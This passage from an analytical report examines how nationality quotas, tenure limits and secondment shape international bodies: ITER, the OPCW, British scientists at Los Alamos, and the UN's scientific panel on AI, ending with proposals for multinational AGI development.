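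The researchers attribute the experts' new loyalties largely to their daily work. The experts spend all day with Commission colleagues, answer to a Commission manager and hear little from their home governments. The loyalties faded after the experts returned home, which fits this explanation better than it fits a lasting change of outlook.

These results are based on what officials said about themselves, and few would tell a researcher that they were working for their government. The experts had also mostly worked on routine policy in a union of friendly states. The study therefore provides little evidence about an official whose government cares intensely about one issue and is prepared to end the official's career over it.

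The Soviet and Chinese cases suggest that a government's control over the individual matters more than the loan itself. Danish experts in Brussels and Soviet translators in New York were both on secondment. A Dane who ignored a request from Copenhagen risked an awkward conversation, while Yakimetz, one of the Soviet translators, thought he had to seek asylum. An organization can weaken this control by paying the salary itself, choosing among several candidates and letting people stay on without their government's consent, but it can do very little about their promotion at home.

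### The case for borrowing staff

International organizations borrow staff from governments partly because some skills exist almost entirely there. Few people outside the armed forces know how to move a battalion across a continent, and the knowledge of those who have left the forces becomes dated after a few years. Loans also let an organization start quickly, as the war crimes tribunals did with borrowed investigators, and avoid lifetime contracts for work that may last two years. But lent staff take their experience with them when they leave, and Cuba complained in 1997 that gratis personnel had damaged the UN's institutional memory.

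Lending staff can also make governments more willing to cooperate. A foreign ministry may share a sensitive report more readily with an office where one of its diplomats works, and that diplomat can explain to colleagues why the ministry objects to a proposal. This is partly why the EU brought national diplomats into its diplomatic service.

Finally, seconded staff take home what they have learned. The UN Administrative Tribunal saw this as a benefit of rotating Chinese language staff, whose training would be useful to relations between China and the UN after their return. The United States told the budget committee in 1997 that the officers it lent had brought back insight into how the UN worked. In the same debate, Cuba complained that lending states were gaining first-hand knowledge of the organization and access to sensitive information. Most of this knowledge went to the countries that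 could afford to lend the most people.

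## Technical bodies: national shares at ITER and seven-year limits at the OPCW

UN peacekeeping headquarters borrowed officers because few people outside the armed forces could do the work. Organizations built around one technology have few qualified people to choose from for most of their posts, so a composition rule that narrows the choice further, or sends people away once they are trained, harms them more. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in the south of France, has divided its senior posts among the members that fund it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which checks that states comply with the treaty banning those weapons, has no national shares but makes most of its professional staff leave after seven years.

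### How seven members divide a reactor

ITER's members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. They want to develop fusion, which releases energy by joining light atoms, far enough to design a demonstration power plant. The EU contributes five elevenths of the construction and the other six members one eleventh each, according to Loarte (2026), an ITER presentation.

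The members pay partly in cash and partly in kind, by having their own suppliers make parts of the machine and then delivering them. About 90 per cent of the components arrive this way. Each member has set up a "Domestic Agency" for this purpose, with its own staff and budget, according to the ITER Organization's *2023 ITER Annual Report*. The United States, for example, has delivered modules of the central solenoid, the magnet in the middle of the machine. The central organization assembles the parts and answers to French regulators as the nuclear operator. A council of the members' representatives appoints its director-general and approves its budget.

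Under ITER's founding treaty, the director-general is to hire staff on their qualifications while keeping posts in some proportion to contributions. The table compares the distribution of posts with contributions, using 2024 staff figures from ITER Organization (2025).

| Member | Share of contributions | Share of 1,092 staff | Staff share ÷ contribution share |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 45.5% | 64.0% | 1.41 |
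| China | 9.1% | 8.9% | 0.98 |
| Russia | 9.1% | 8.5% | 0.94 |
| South Korea | 9.1% | 6.4% | 0.70 |
| Japan | 9.1% | 4.6% | 0.51 |
| United States | 9.1% | 3.8% | 0.42 |
| India | 9.1% | 2.2% | 0.24 |
| Others | – | 1.6% | – |

A strictly proportional staff would include about 99 Americans and 99 Indians. ITER had roughly 41 and 24.

Part of the European surplus comes from the site, since an organization in Provence will hire most of its secretaries and technicians nearby. But only 222 staff were in support jobs, and even if all of them were European, Europeans still held about 55 per cent of the 870 professional and higher posts. Distance must put some candidates off, and ITER Organization (2026) lists better benefits for expatriates and parents among its recent measures. But distance can't be the whole explanation, because China and Russia are also far away and nearly fill their shares.

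The council has asked for a more balanced staff, and by 2023 the organization had an action plan to diversify it by member and gender, according to the ITER Organization. The plan has had little effect so far. Europeans, the largest group, made up 62.7 per cent of staff in Loarte's 2026 figures. The compulsory staff cuts that the council approved in July 2026 could easily change members' shares more than the plan has. Renouveau & Démocratie (2026), a union of EU staff, complains that some people who were meeting their objectives learned that their posts would be cut. The staff figures exclude ITER's "project associates", non-staff workers mostly lent by members' institutes, who numbered 244 in 2021.

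### A deputy for each member

ITER's members shared the top posts by country, with little regard to how much each contributed. According to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues*, Japan received the right to name the first director-general as consolation for losing the contest for the site to the EU. The partners then extended that right, and Osamu Motojima became the second Japanese director-general.

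Every member also supplied a deputy director-general, who ran a large technical or administrative department. The council, not the director-general, elected these deputies. ITER Organization's *Council elects two new* reports that in November 2013 the council chose Mary Erlenborn "for the US" to run general administration and Joo-Shik Bak "for Korea" as chief engineer. The one remaining vacancy was India's to fill, and Motojima hoped to have an Indian candidate soon.

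The deputies also officially represented their members. Motojima called them an "essential communication link" to the Domestic Agencies, and he had a point, because ITER depends on seven agencies for its parts and needs managers whom they trust. But the two roles can conflict. If the engineers want to alter a component that a deputy's country is already manufacturing, the deputy has to decide what is best for the reactor while also representing the government that would pay for the change.

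The ITER treaty requires an outside assessment of the management every two years. An American firm led by William Madia, a former director of two US national laboratories, carried out the 2013 assessment, which the council received at its November meeting that year (ITER Organization, 2013). *Pull together for fusion*, an article arguing for reform, quotes the assessment's harsh verdict that decision-making was "ill-defined and poorly implemented". The article itself links stalemates at ITER to national posts. It blames them on the way the treaty set up the organization, and the first fault it lists is that members' deputies ran the departments.

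Motojima and Robert Iotti, the American who became chair of the council in January 2014, disagreed about how binding the national claims were. Motojima told Physics Today that he had sometimes been unable to appoint the most qualified person regardless of nationality. Iotti replied that Motojima had always had that power but had not always been willing to resist political pressure. Motojima was defending his own record, and Iotti led the body whose members were applying the pressure, but both agreed that the pressure existed.

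Fusion Power Associates reported that in February 2014 the council unanimously approved reforms in response to all the recommendations. Bernard Bigot, the head of France's atomic energy commission, then replaced Motojima, according to Science's *ITER fusion project names French nuclear official as new chief*. ITER has since dropped the system of one deputy per member, and by 2024 it had two deputies, one for science and technology and one for corporate matters.

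After Bigot died in 2022, Pietro Barabaschi, an Italian, took over. Once the members stopped reserving the top post for Japan, it went to EU nationals twice in a row. The old arrangement had evidently kept the EU, the largest contributor, out of a post it could otherwise win.

### How much of the delay came from national shares?

By early 2014 ITER's expected completion date had slipped from 2016 to 2018 and then to 2020, and its estimated cost had tripled to at least €16 billion, according to a news report reproduced on the blog The Dragon's Tales (2014). Sharing out posts by nationality probably slowed decisions, but the project had several other problems as well.

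One was the division of the components, which is a national share of contracts instead of posts. *Pull together for fusion* describes an almost endless exchange between the central organization, the members and their suppliers, which had already cost ITER tens of millions of euros. Even €100 million would be less than 1 per cent of the increase in ITER's cost, which was more than €10 billion if the cost had tripled to €16 billion. The true effect must be larger, because every month of delay adds another month of salaries and contracts, but nobody seems to have measured it separately.

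Another was the novelty of the job. Steve Cowley, who then ran Britain's fusion laboratory, pointed out that ITER had to create a project, a design, a laboratory and an institutional culture all at once. Iotti said the assessment could be read as an indictment of Motojima, but that some of the obstacles were outside Motojima's control.

The schedule slipped again after the reform removed the national deputies, which is weak evidence that they were not the main problem. According to the ITER Organization, Barabaschi presented a new baseline, the project's overall plan and timetable, to the council in 2024. Under that plan, research begins only in 2034. The deputies may have left behind bad designs and contracts that took years to surface. Still, the main cause seems more likely to be the arrangement that survived the reform, in which each member builds its own pieces, because a director-general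 can overrule a deputy but can't easily move a half-built magnet to another country's factory.

In-kind supply also explains why a member can care little about its share of the staff. The United States has fewer than half the staff its contribution would justify, but ITER cannot run without the magnet that American suppliers are making.

### Seven years and out

The OPCW's members adopted the staff regulation on length of service in July 1999, about two years after the organization opened. It was meant to stop the OPCW from becoming a career organization, according to CBW Events, which publishes reports from meetings on chemical and biological weapons. Such a rule is attractive because it prevents anyone from staying in a post for 30 years, regularly opens vacancies for countries with few nationals on the staff, and brings in people with recent experience from industry or military laboratories.

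The seven-year limit covers nearly all professional staff, with language staff as the main exception. It doesn't cover support staff, according to the OPCW's *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (2023). The director-general has a separate limit of two four-year terms. The treaty's hiring rule repeats the UN Charter's formula on competence and geography.

A limit of this kind fixes a minimum rate of turnover:

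yearly turnover = 1 ÷ average length of stay

If everyone stays the full seven years, 14 per cent of the staff leave each year, and the average employee has been there for three and a half years. If early departures reduce the average stay to five years, turnover rises to 20 per cent. The OPCW had 231 professional and higher staff in February 2022, so it would have had to replace around 30 of them a year even if everyone stayed seven years. With an average stay of 20 years, the number would have been about 12.

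Replacing OPCW inspectors is hard because few people have handled chemical weapons lawfully. The pool is also shrinking because states have destroyed the stockpiles they declared, which ended most of the work on which earlier inspectors trained.

The member states have responded with a series of exceptions.

| Decision | What it allows | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2014, renewed in 2017 and 2019 | Rehiring former inspectors; since 2019 for up to three years, and only if nobody else is qualified | 20% of inspectors (2019) |
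| 2023 | Keeping staff beyond seven years, one year at a time, for up to three years | 10 posts |
| 2025 | Rehiring former staff once, for another seven years, normally after a three-year break | 20 posts |

OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2019) calls rehiring a "critical requirement to ensure continuity" in the inspectorate. The inspectorate had 89 professional staff in February 2022, so the 20 per cent ceiling would have allowed about 17 rehired inspectors. Rehired inspectors are expected to pass on more of their knowledge than they did the first time, and the duties listed in an OPCW vacancy notice, *Inspector (P-4) Rehire*, include coaching and knowledge transfer.

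OPCW (2023) goes further and concedes that the limit may keep the Secretariat from carrying out its mandate as well as it could. This is fairly strong evidence, because it comes from the governments that made the rule and have kept it for more than two decades. But it is vague, since the decisions do not mention a single inspection that went badly or late for lack of experienced staff. The Secretariat, which briefed the delegations on turnover and the limit's effects, would also naturally like more freedom in hiring.

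Together, the 2023 and 2025 exceptions cover 30 posts, or 13 per cent of the 2022 professional staff. They raise the maximum service from seven years to seventeen, with up to ten years in a first stint and another seven after a break. The OPCW still calls itself a non-career organization, which is true for most of its staff. The members will review the rehiring rule in 2027.

### The quarrel over rehiring

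Delegations took longer to agree on rehiring former staff than on extensions. In 2023 the ambassadors of New Zealand and Panama held five meetings on the seven-year limit, and the great majority of delegations supported modest changes. But some refused to accept the general rehiring of former staff because they feared it would further disadvantage under-represented regions.

Their reasoning is sound. Former OPCW staff reflect the organization's past recruitment, and in 2022 almost half of the professionals were from the Western group. If the organization rehired 20 former staff in the same proportions, nine or ten would be Western, and each would hold for another seven years a post that a first-time candidate from, say, Ghana might have won. The time limit therefore serves partly to spread posts among countries, and each exception made for the sake of experience weakens that effect.

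The objectors agreed in March 2025. The decision in OPCW (2025) requires the director-general to report each year on how rehiring and the other changes affect geographical recruitment, which may have helped persuade them. By then the OPCW also had an action plan for under-represented regions, with outreach and closer tracking of applicants, and had taken part in seven recruitment events there during 2024. In November, Bangladesh (2025) acknowledged some encouraging steps but said that its region still had too few professional posts.

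Time limits and national shares damage an expert body in different ways. At ITER, national shares did their damage at appointment, because the council looked for an Indian or a Korean before it looked for a manager, though whoever it chose could then stay and learn. Only a few posts were affected, but each controlled a whole department. The OPCW can recruit from almost the entire world, but its seven-year limit forces it to part with the people it has trained. The limit affects nearly every professional job, and the harm depends on how long the job takes to learn. Two years of learning take up 29 per cent of a seven-year term, but only 10 per cent of a 20-year career. The limit is a nuisance for a budget officer, but it could be serious for someone who has to recognize a corroded shell in a field.

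### Who refills the posts

Everyone covered by the seven-year limit in February 2010 should have left by February 2017, so comparing the staff of 2010 and 2022 shows what happens to countries' shares when nearly all of the people change. The table draws on the OPCW's *Implementation of the Tenure Policy* (2010) and *Annual Report on the Composition of the Technical Secretariat* (2022), and sorts the 2022 staff into regional groups. The 2022 count includes eleven directors and other senior officials, whom the 2010 count may have left out.

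| Professional staff | February 2010 | February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 326 | 231 |
| Western European and others | 128 (39%) | 110 (48%) |
| Asian | 87 (27%) | 44 (19%) |
| Eastern European | 54 (17%) | 30 (13%) |
| African | 36 (11%) | 29 (13%) |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 21 (6%) | 18 (8%) |
| United States | 22 (6.7%) | 17 (7.4%) |
| India | 30 (9.2%) | 16 (6.9%) |
| China | 17 (5.2%) | 10 (4.3%) |
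| United Kingdom | 22 (6.7%) | 9 (3.9%) |
| Russia | 17 (5.2%) | 5 (2.2%) |

The Western share rose. Most of the Western officials from 2010 had left, but other Westerners had replaced them and had also taken some posts previously held by Asians and Eastern Europeans. Bangladesh's complaint fits these figures well.

The OPCW had more or less acknowledged in a 2010 note that this could happen, stating that the time limit has "no impact whatsoever" on the criteria for appointments. When the limit creates a vacancy, the post goes to whoever looks best on paper, which favours countries with large chemical industries, military laboratories and universities. The limit does spread posts among people, but whether it spreads them among countries depends on who applies.

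New Americans replaced those who left in almost equal numbers, and the American share rose slightly as the staff shrank. Americans have never dominated the staff, however. The OPCW divides its costs roughly as the UN does, so the United States pays a share of them about three times its nationals' share of the professional posts. The strongest states are even less represented in the inspectorate, where the five permanent members of the Security Council supplied 14 of the 89 professionals in 2022. India supplied nine, and Brazil and Zimbabwe seven each.

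Britain and Russia did not refill their posts, although both have plenty of trained people. Russia's number fell by 70 per cent while the whole staff shrank by 29 per cent. The full-scale invasion of Ukraine can't be the reason, because the count dates from nine days before it. Whatever the cause, the seven-year limit made a fall of this size possible within a few years. In an organization of lifelong officials, Russians hired in 2005 might have stayed until 2030. At the OPCW a country has to keep winning competitions, and it loses its people quickly if it stops putting forward good candidates or the Secretariat stops choosing its candidates.

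Neither rule did much to reduce the largest contributors' influence through ordinary staff. At ITER, the reserved senior posts did limit the EU's influence, but Europeans filled most of the jobs below them, and the site stayed in France. At the OPCW, the rule constrains individual staff and may slightly strengthen their governments. An inspector who must leave by a known date needs another employer, which for a chemical weapons specialist will often be a ministry or an army laboratory at home.

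## British scientists in the secret American atomic bomb project

Inspectors who leave the OPCW take expert knowledge home, but most of the organization's work is not secret from its member states. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, was secret even from most of the US government. Because it also employed several dozen scientists on loan from Britain, it is the closest historical case of a secret laboratory with staff from more than one country.

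### The Quebec Agreement

Britain was ahead in atomic bomb research at first. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at Birmingham University, calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, rather than the tons physicists had assumed. President Franklin Roosevelt suggested a joint project in October 1941, but Prime Minister Winston Churchill took two months to send a cool reply (Lee, *Crucial?*, 2022). By mid-1942 the Americans had overtaken the British and were sharing less. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British work, worried that Britain's early research was "a dwindling asset" (quoted in Brown, *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*).

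Roosevelt and Churchill restored cooperation in the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), which they signed on 19 August. According to Lee, Churchill accepted American command of the Normandy landings in return. The agreement had five parts:

- Neither country would use the bomb against the other.
- Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent.
- Neither would give information about it to anyone else without the other's consent.
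- The US president would decide how far Britain could profit commercially from the work after the war.
- A Combined Policy Committee in Washington would oversee the cooperation.

The Committee had three American members, two British and one Canadian. Canada did not sign the agreement, but in a letter now at the Churchill Archives Centre (1943), Churchill proposed giving it a seat because of its role in the project. The members were to agree on a programme of work, keep it under review, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes about what the agreement meant.

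The Americans held half the seats and so had no majority, which was generous to Britain given what each country was spending. *The British Mission* (Fakley, 1983) reports that Britain spent only about half a million pounds on its own project in 1943, or roughly $2 million at the wartime exchange rate. The Americans already expected theirs to cost more than $1 billion.

But the seats carried little power. The agreement had no voting rule and left the Committee "subject to the control of the respective Governments". The Committee met only eight times in two years. Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, learned on the morning of the first meeting that he was its chairman. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who directed the Manhattan Project, answered to a separate, all-American committee.

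### What the British could see

The agreement let members of the Committee and their immediate technical advisers discuss everything. Scientists could exchange ideas freely with others working on the same part of the research. For large plants, the Committee had to approve special arrangements, based on whether sharing would help to finish the bomb sooner.

Most of the project's workers were at its production plants. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which enriched uranium, had close to 75,000 workers in the summer of 1945, and Hanford in Washington state, which produced plutonium, had almost 51,000 at its peak. Los Alamos in New Mexico, where scientists designed the bombs, had several thousand. The British team there eventually numbered 19, according to Fakley, or less than 1 per cent of the staff. Lee gives a looser upper limit of about 30.

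| Place or programme | Work | British access |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Bomb design | 19 people in American groups, but not in those preparing or studying plutonium |
| Berkeley | Separating uranium with magnets | About 35 people, fully integrated |
| Gaseous diffusion programme | Separating uranium by passing gas through barriers | A team that left by autumn 1944 |
| Hanford | Producing plutonium | No data on the reactors |

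The 19 held more senior posts than their number would suggest. Six led joint groups and a seventh led a section. Frisch's group was the first to demonstrate how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, and Egon Bretscher joined the group already thinking about fusion weapons, later known as hydrogen bombs. William Penney, an expert on blast waves, was the only Briton on the committee that listed Japanese targets. According to Piccolo's *Los Alamos and the British Mission* (2023), he also calculated the height at which the bombs should explode.

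Most of the British scientists worked on bomb assembly and implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze plutonium until it detonates. A British physicist could therefore know how to set off a plutonium bomb without knowing how to make the plutonium.

The British scientists' posts gave Britain little bargaining power. Groves often praised the scientists but said that the United States could have managed without them. Lee agrees that the Americans would still have beaten Germany to the bomb, but thinks they might not have had one ready by August 1945. If Lee is right, the most Britain could have threatened was to delay the project, which it did not want to do during the war.

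### Montreal and the French scientists

Britain and Canada also had a joint laboratory in Montreal. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Manhattan Project*, its purpose was to develop a nuclear reactor, not a weapon. The reactor would use heavy water, a form of water that slows down neutrons. But reactors produce plutonium, so this was the kind of knowledge the Americans were most reluctant to share. Before the agreement, they had stopped sending information on plutonium and on how to produce heavy water, which delayed the laboratory's work.

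In 1944 the Americans agreed to supply heavy water for a reactor in Canada and data from their own research reactors, but they still withheld data on the Hanford reactors and on how to extract plutonium chemically. Two equally able chemists could therefore have very different access to information, depending on whether they worked for the Americans in Chicago or for the British and Canadians in Montreal. Even so, Lew Kowarski, one of the French group in Montreal, recalled that the staff there knew about the three main American sites and knew that Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, was at Los Alamos or on his way there.

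The French scientists were a harder problem. Several had worked in Paris with the physicist Frédéric Joliot and escaped to Britain with a stock of heavy water when France fell in 1940. Some knew the laboratory's secrets and expected to go home, but France was not a party to the agreement, so Britain could not tell the French government anything about the bomb without American consent.

By 1944 they were in touch with former colleagues who had joined the Free French government in Algiers, and through them with Joliot in occupied Paris. Hans von Halban, one of the senior scientists from Montreal, later talked to Joliot directly. When Halban returned to London, Groves had agents question him and concluded that he had disclosed "vital information" that Americans had developed with American money. This account comes from Groves's memoir, which is excerpted in Isegoria's blog post *France acquired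 a bargaining power out of all proportion*. Groves was hardly neutral, since Brown describes him as anglophobic, and Joliot may already have guessed much of the information.

Even if Halban had said nothing, the information would soon have reached France, because a British promise not to share it could not stop French scientists from taking home what they had learned. Halban, Kowarski and two colleagues gradually went back and helped restart atomic research there, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, and France had a bomb by 1960.

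### Klaus Fuchs: nationality and loyalty

Klaus Fuchs was born in Germany, took refuge in Britain and became a British citizen. The British government cleared him for secret work, and the Americans relied on that clearance when he joined the Manhattan Project. At Los Alamos he obtained material on both fission and fusion weapons and passed it to the Soviet Union. He was not exposed until February 1950. Brown thinks Fuchs's spying largely explains how the Soviet Union could test an implosion bomb as early as 1949.

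Excluding everyone born in an enemy country would have kept out Frisch and Peierls as well as Fuchs. Judging by the names in Fakley, Lee and Piccolo, seven of the 19 members of the Los Alamos team came from continental Europe, including four of the six group leaders. Of the seven, only Fuchs is known to have spied, so excluding them all would have deprived the project of six others. It would also have missed spies such as Alan Nunn May, a British physicist at the Montreal laboratory who went to prison after the exposure of a Soviet spy network in Canada. Another was Donald Maclean, who handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington from 1944 to 1948 and defected in 1951.

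Nationality rules assume that people with divided loyalties will probably favour their own country. Fuchs was loyal to the Soviet Union, where he was neither born nor a citizen, so checking his birthplace and passport would not have exposed him. Better vetting might have caught him, but the agreement set no common standard for vetting. Each government had to trust the other's checks, so one careless clearance could expose both countries' secrets.

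A Soviet agent reported details of the agreement to Moscow on 4 September 1943, sixteen days after Roosevelt and Churchill signed it. The information probably came from Fuchs, who was still in Britain. The US Congress did not learn of the agreement until 1947.

### The McMahon Act and the British bomb

Britain had expected cooperation to outlast the war. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944; "Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the bomb project), the two leaders promised "full collaboration" on military and commercial uses after Japan's defeat, until both countries agreed to end it. According to Brown, Roosevelt told no one in his government about this promise before he died in April 1945.

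In November 1945, Roosevelt's successor, Harry Truman, and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a new promise of "full and effective cooperation". The British then asked for help with plants to produce plutonium. Truman refused, saying that the phrase covered only basic science and that nobody had told him otherwise. Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, also records an American worry that Britain was too exposed to attack to be a safe place for such plants.

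The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, usually called the McMahon Act after the senator who introduced it, put the American programme under a civilian commission and banned the communication of "restricted data". The ban covered civilian as well as military information, carried penalties up to death, and made no exception for Britain. Congress passed the law without knowing about the wartime agreement. British scientists lost access even to reports they had written themselves. The last of them at Los Alamos, Ernest Titterton, left on 12 April 1947.

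By then Britain had secretly decided to build its own bomb. Penney led the work, and Britain tested a plutonium device in Australia on 3 October 1952.

It is hard to say how much the wartime posts helped. Fakley, an official at Britain's Ministry of Defence, writes that the British programme would have been very different without them. Lee points out that the returning scientists had only fragmentary knowledge, because the Manhattan Project had kept its parts separate. They still needed to learn how to make unusually precise components and, above all, how to produce the plutonium.

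The timetable gives some support to Lee's caution. Britain took five years and nine months from its decision to its first test, about twice as long as the Manhattan Project took after Groves assumed command. The comparison is rough, because Britain was much poorer and no longer at war. The British had seen the design of the bomb but not the production of plutonium, so they probably saved much more time on the design. The Soviet Union had no official posts at Los Alamos, but it had Fuchs's material and a huge programme of its own, and it tested a bomb three years before Britain.

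### What happened to the right of consent

The consent clause gave Britain a written veto over using the bomb against Japan. In April 1945 Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson, a British member of the Combined Policy Committee, told London that the Americans would soon need an answer. Churchill and Anderson discussed the form of the consent, and Churchill initialled his approval on 1 July. Three days later the Committee "took note" that both governments had agreed, according to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945). Britain's consent was unconditional and covered every target in Japan.

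Hymans (2009), in *Britain and Hiroshima*, compares two explanations for this quick approval. Britain's official historians thought that its leaders knew they were too weak to object and hoped that being agreeable would win them cooperation after the war. Other historians think that Churchill wanted the bomb, mainly to put pressure on the Soviet Union. Hymans argues that both accounts treat Britain as if it had a single view, even though Churchill had prevented a discussion.

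Anderson, Ambassador Lord Halifax and Churchill's science adviser Lord Cherwell all had doubts about using the bomb without more diplomacy first. Halifax went to Stimson on his own initiative to suggest giving Japan 48 hours' warning. Churchill refused to inform the full Cabinet or the military chiefs. When Anderson asked him to tell more people, he wrote in the margin, "What can they do about it?" Clement Attlee, who replaced him as prime minister less than two weeks before Hiroshima, said he had known "absolutely nothing" about the weapon.

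Hymans's evidence suggests that secrecy weakened the veto inside Britain before anyone could test it against the Americans. A wider group might have asked for a warning to Japan or an agreement on control of the bomb after the war. It is much less clear that the Americans would have listened. They asked for Britain's consent, so they took the clause seriously to some extent, but they had the bombs, the aircraft and the crews. If Britain had refused, it could have protested, caused problems over uranium supplies or called its scientists home, though the scientists had done most of their work by July 1945.

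Uranium gave Britain more bargaining power. Under an arrangement of July 1946, Britain received half of all newly available ore, far more than it could use, while the American programme ran short. When Congress's atomic energy committee learned in 1947 of this arrangement and the consent clause, the US government reopened negotiations. A deal in January 1948 gave the Americans most of the ore and promised Britain information in nine areas, though Arneson concedes that the Americans shared less than Britain wanted. The *Quebec Agreement* ended, along with its consent clause, but the Combined Policy Committee continued.

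Britain soon had reason to regret losing the clause. American bombers had been in the country since 1948 without an explicit agreement on how the United States could use them, and a Soviet attack on their bases would have killed Britons. In 1950, after Truman remarked casually about using atomic bombs in Korea, Attlee went to Washington for reassurance. Truman was ready to promise to get British consent before using the bomb, but his secretary of state, Dean Acheson, stopped him.

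The posts at Los Alamos gave Britain knowledge that no later law could take back, and that knowledge helped end the American monopoly on the bomb among the Western allies. The posts did not reduce American control of the wartime programme. Penney could advise on which Japanese cities to bomb and at what height, but no British scientist at Los Alamos had the authority to stop the bombing.

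## Nationality rules in AI bodies and proposals

The UN already has a nationality cap on its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, where at most two of the 40 members can come from any one country. The panel is a group of scientific advisers who review existing research, not a laboratory, and it has no secrets comparable to those of Los Alamos.

### Two members per country

The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025 without a vote. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General recommends 40 people and the Assembly appoints them for three years. The list can include "no more than two selected candidates of the same nationality or affiliation" and no UN employees. Members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. They elect two co-chairs, one from a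 developed country and one from a developing country.

The final cap combines limits from two earlier drafts. The June 2025 draft limited only how many members could share a nationality, so one company could have supplied all 40 members if its staff had enough different nationalities. A July draft (UN, 2025) limited only how many could share an affiliation, so all 40 could have been Americans from twenty US universities. Unlike the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the final text has no test for deciding which nationality counts when a person has two.

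More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the UN's *FAQ*, so about one in 65 got a place. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The Secretary-General had to give "due consideration" to government nominees, but a nomination did not guarantee a seat. Governments had more say over who sat on the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a separate review of the science. For that panel, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one representative.

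The United States demanded a recorded vote on the UN appointments. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. AP (2026) reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and criticized "the non-transparent way" the UN had chosen it. She said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

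Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. According to a UN meeting record, Ukraine's delegate said Neznamov's links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank, raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not vote against Neznamov without also voting against the other 39 members.

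### Nationality and employer

The members come from 37 countries. Only China, Germany and the United States have two each, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. The table sorts the nationalities listed in the UN's *Panel Members* by UN regional group.

| Regional group | Share of UN member states | Panel members | Share of panel |
|---|---|---|---|
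| African | 28% | 8 | 20% |
| Asia-Pacific | 28% | 10 | 25% |
| Eastern European | 12% | 3 | 7.5% |
| Latin American and Caribbean | 17% | 4 | 10% |
| Western European and others | 15% | 15 | 37.5% |

The Western group has an even larger share of the panel than of the International Court of Justice, where it will have a third of the judges from February 2027. A cap on each country does little to limit a group with many qualified candidates from many countries.

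The members' employers are less evenly spread across countries than their nationalities. At least ten of the 40 members are affiliated with American universities or companies, though only two of the ten are American. Four of them work for Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce, and are nationals of Ethiopia, France, Germany and Italy. Two members, one Senegalese and one Latvian, are affiliated with Princeton University, and two is the most the cap allows from one employer. But the cap counts each employer separately, so twenty American employers could supply the whole panel if no more than two members shared a nationality.

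A French researcher at Google DeepMind has no obvious reason to favour the United States, but may well be reluctant to criticize Google. The EU (2025) rules for the expert panel that advises on its AI Act are stricter about ties to companies, and call for experts independent of any AI provider. Such a rule would have excluded several members of the UN panel, along with their inside knowledge of how companies build and test AI.

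### What the panel can decide

The panel's main task is to write a yearly report that summarizes the evidence on AI without recommending particular policies. It can also publish briefs on subjects it chooses. It can't set or enforce rules, and its mandate excludes military AI. Its influence therefore depends on which subjects it emphasizes and whether governments believe it.

According to the UN, the panel's findings do not need UN approval. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested an Advisory Council that could amend the panel's reports by a two-thirds vote and would approve the final text, arguing that this would encourage political support. The resolution includes no such council, which protects the scientists' wording but makes it easier for governments to ignore the reports. The Assembly can still reconsider the panel's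 terms of reference in its 2027 review.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI chose Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as co-chairs in March 2026. Its first report, the *Preliminary Report* published in July, warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, argue that the panel has not shown that it is independent. They point out that its donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. The panel had not published the amounts donated or its members' individual declarations of interest. They also think that the panel's report emphasizes the most advanced AI in a way that matches the research interests of some prominent members. They stress that none of this proves capture. Dignum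 belonged to the advisory body that first recommended the panel, so the criticism does not come from an opponent of the idea.

In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The nationality cap does not limit this kind of influence, just as the UN's desirable ranges do not count donor-funded staff.

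The United States has two of the panel's 40 seats and no veto, but it has little to lose because nothing the panel writes can bind it. Governments that accepted this cap without a vote may not accept a similar one in an organization that builds powerful AI.

### Three plans for building AI together

Several groups have proposed such an organization. Most of them focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the work people can.

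*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), is the oldest of the three plans compared here. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computing power.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) instead proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI research that can't individually keep up with the United States and China. The partnership would include neither the United States nor China.

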